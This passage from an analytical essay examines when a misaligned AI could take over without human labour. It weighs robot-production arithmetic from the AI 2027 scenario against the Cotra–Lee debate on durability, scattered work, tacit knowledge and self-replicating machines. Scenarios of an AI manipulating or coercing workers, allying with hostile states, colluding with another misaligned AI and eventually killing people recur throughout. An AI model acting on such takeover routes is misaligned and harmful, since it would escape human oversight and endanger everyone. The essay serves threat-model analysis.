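| 90% | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

An AI industry that grew tenfold would have to go from 90% to 99% automation just to keep the number of human workers the same. That number matters for takeover because an AI that needed a few thousand people could perhaps coerce them or find willing helpers, which would be much harder with millions. Cotra also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how easily they could replace the last few people.

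The same figures allow a rough check of the robot numbers in *AI 2027*. A robot that matched a human worker and ran around the clock would do the work of 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so about 7 million robots could replace 30 million people. Factories making a million robots a month from the end of 2028 would produce that many by August 2029, even if their output stopped growing. If the work had grown tenfold by then, it would take 71 million robots. The factories would reach that total in late 2030 if their output doubled every 7.6 months, as the scenario's notes imply.

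This calculation favors the scenario, because many of the scenario's robots are vehicles, drones or fixed machines that couldn't replace a repair crew. Still, it suggests that the AI would need far fewer robots to do without people than to fill the oceans. At the stated growth rate, the robot economy wouldn't cover 1% of the Earth's surface until around early 2035. The killing could come several years later than mid-2030 if the AI acts when people get in its way, as in the full story, but the date could stay close to 2030 if it acts as soon as it has enough robots, as in the summary.

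An AI could also act slightly before it was self-sufficient, if it could build the missing robots before its supplies ran out. Suppose it needs M robots in the long run, has fuel and spare parts for T years, and can double its robots every D years. It could then start with

M / 2^(T/D)

robots. With M at 7 million and supplies for three years, that is about 900,000 robots if they double every year, or 3 million if they take two and a half years. However, the formula works only if the robots already have every industry they need to multiply. If they couldn't make chips, for example, they would eventually run out of them however many robots they started with.

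### Cotra and Lee on when it could happen

Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, is much more sceptical than Cotra. In Asterisk, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance it will never happen.

Part of their disagreement is about the robots that already exist. Lee thinks nobody has yet built a humanoid robot that has a person's abilities, is cheap to run and is durable. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype that really matches a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

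Going from one robot to 100 million takes about 27 doublings, so Lee's estimate implies a doubling every four and a half to nine months. That is about as fast as humanoid production has grown recently, doubling every six to eight months or so. Lee mainly disagrees with the faster forecasters about when this growth will start. His median is 50 years, so he must expect it to take several decades to develop a suitable robot or overcome the other obstacles.

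Cotra thinks the count may already have started. She suspects that software is the main reason humanoids aren't useful yet, as it once was for self-driving cars. She asked Lee whether it wouldn't be right to extend the trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year.

Lee accepts this for manufacturing costs, which tend to fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think it works for repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week wouldn't be worth using, however cheaply a factory could make it. He compares the problem to the software of Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago the software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That step means making a hundred times fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes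 come from situations that engineers rarely see. Even now that the technology works, Waymo needs years to build up its fleet.

The comparison with Waymo is a good reason to doubt forecasts based only on extending production trends, but it is less useful for judging what an AI could do in an emergency, because Waymo has to satisfy regulators and earn a profit. Lee himself says that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week. At a larger scale this would be very wasteful. If 7 million robots each lasted only a week and nobody could repair them, factories would have to make over 360 million a year, thirty times the production rate in AI 2027 at the end of 2028.

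#### The last one per cent

Lee's other main argument is that some of the work would still need people long after robots had taken over most of it. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. These jobs are spread around the world. If the AI's factories need metal from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. So the AI couldn't gather a few thousand skilled people in one place and have them do the rest.

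Companies also have little reason to automate the last part of a job. A simple robot bolted to the floor might do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it a box of parts. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and then expand production with people still doing the rest. He would therefore take rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even ones that weren't very good, as a sign that he was wrong. He says cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

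Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will do the odd jobs. Programmers once automated mental tasks one at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Then AI companies trained models on a wide range of text, and the models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. She expects something similar for physical work, so people wouldn't need to design a robot for each task. Unlike Lee, she imagines millions of robots doing most of the work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps.

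Her reply is convincing about the cost of developing the software, but every mine would still need a capable robot. An AI that only wanted to sustain itself could manage with robots in fewer places, however. It wouldn't need farms, hospitals, clothes or most of the products that people buy, and it could get all its copper from a few large mines. Clara Collier, who hosted the discussion, pointed out that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because each depends on thousands of products that other industries make.

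#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Running a factory takes tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and can't easily put into words. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip plants working again. In Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, thousands of people each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

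Cotra has two answers. First, AI could learn those skills while the workers were still there, because companies could make money by training it to do the workers' jobs. Second, a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to do an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast assumes both that companies automate physical work over the same period as software and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

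Lee isn't sure that automating chip plants would be so profitable. Most routine tasks there are probably automated already, he says, and replacing the remaining staff would save their wages without necessarily making the machines run faster. Collier and Cotra think the larger gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people is hampering attempts to make them in America. Lee agrees that new plants would be profitable, but he suspects they are hard to build because the experts' knowledge is hard to pass on. If so, companies have a strong reason to teach that knowledge to AI, but may find this difficult.

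Cotra's first answer also gives a misaligned AI another reason to wait, since it would need the experts until it had learned what they knew. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept a small version of this problem, saying that in mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of practical experience in most professions and that some people are still briefly better at a few specialised skills. They expect it to catch up quickly because it learns faster than any human and can think at length about everything it does. That may work for skills it can practise many times a day, but chips take months to go through a plant, so even a very clever AI might have to wait months to find out whether a new setting worked.

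Lee's objections are strongest against the idea that rising robot production will lead to self-sufficiency by itself. Cotra doesn't rely on that alone, and if AI becomes much more intelligent, as she predicts, several of his examples could be poor guides. But AI 2027's timeline requires robots to overcome the problems of durability, scattered work and tacit knowledge within about two years of superintelligence. Neither side offers evidence that this could happen so quickly.

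### Could human workers take the robots' place?

An AI could use people as its workforce while it built robots, and not all of them would need to know its plans. In *AI 2027*, the workers in the zones build the factories that will eventually make them unnecessary. Cotra cites the scenario as an example of an AI that reaches self-sufficiency partly by manipulating people.

Some people might help an AI knowingly. The defence officials in AI 2027 worry less about what an AI could do alone than about what it could do with one of America's enemies. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare such an alliance to those of Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and then destroyed the capital with an army of mostly local soldiers. By this analogy, an AI would need allies with physical power and could offer them better weapons or strategy in return.

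Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, making the important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces did what it told them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

Tens of millions of workers would need food, housing, medical care and some reason to cooperate. An AI that depended on them would have to keep much of the human economy going, and its workers could strike or damage its equipment. It could rule people under those conditions, but it couldn't kill them all until it was self-sufficient. Cotra also thinks AI could take over and keep firm control while it still needed people for important physical tasks, so she warns against putting off safety measures until AI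 is obviously self-sufficient.

### Machines that aren't robots

The AI might also skip mass production of robots. In Asterisk, Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI in a datacentre could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they developed tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. In her original post, she imagines that the AIs might eventually run on such machines, which would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AIs running on these machines would not need chip plants or mines.

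If this were possible soon, the number of robots would be a very poor guide to when AI could do without people. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent something so new. Lee thinks a sufficiently capable AI would probably find a solution, but that it might take decades. Human cells repair themselves, and engineers don't know how to make steel and plastic do the same. Similarly, aeroplanes are better than birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

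Bacteria reproduce quickly, but they don't run anything like an AI. Someone would also have to do the laboratory work, so this route still begins with human workers or a modest number of robots. It makes takeover less dependent on mass-produced robots, but the AI would still depend on physical labour at first.

### Robots could help the defenders too

Fast growth in manufacturing would also help people defend themselves against an AI that wanted to take over. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could by then have fitted people's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters to protect the occupants. If so, AI 2027 is inconsistent, because industry advances rapidly in it while people's defences barely change.

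This is a fair criticism of a world with several competing AIs. In *AI 2027*, however, the second-strongest AI is Chinese and also misaligned, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans. The defence would need an AI nearly as capable as the strongest one and on people's side. It would also need factories under human control, but in the story people have handed the planning of new factories to AI by 2028.
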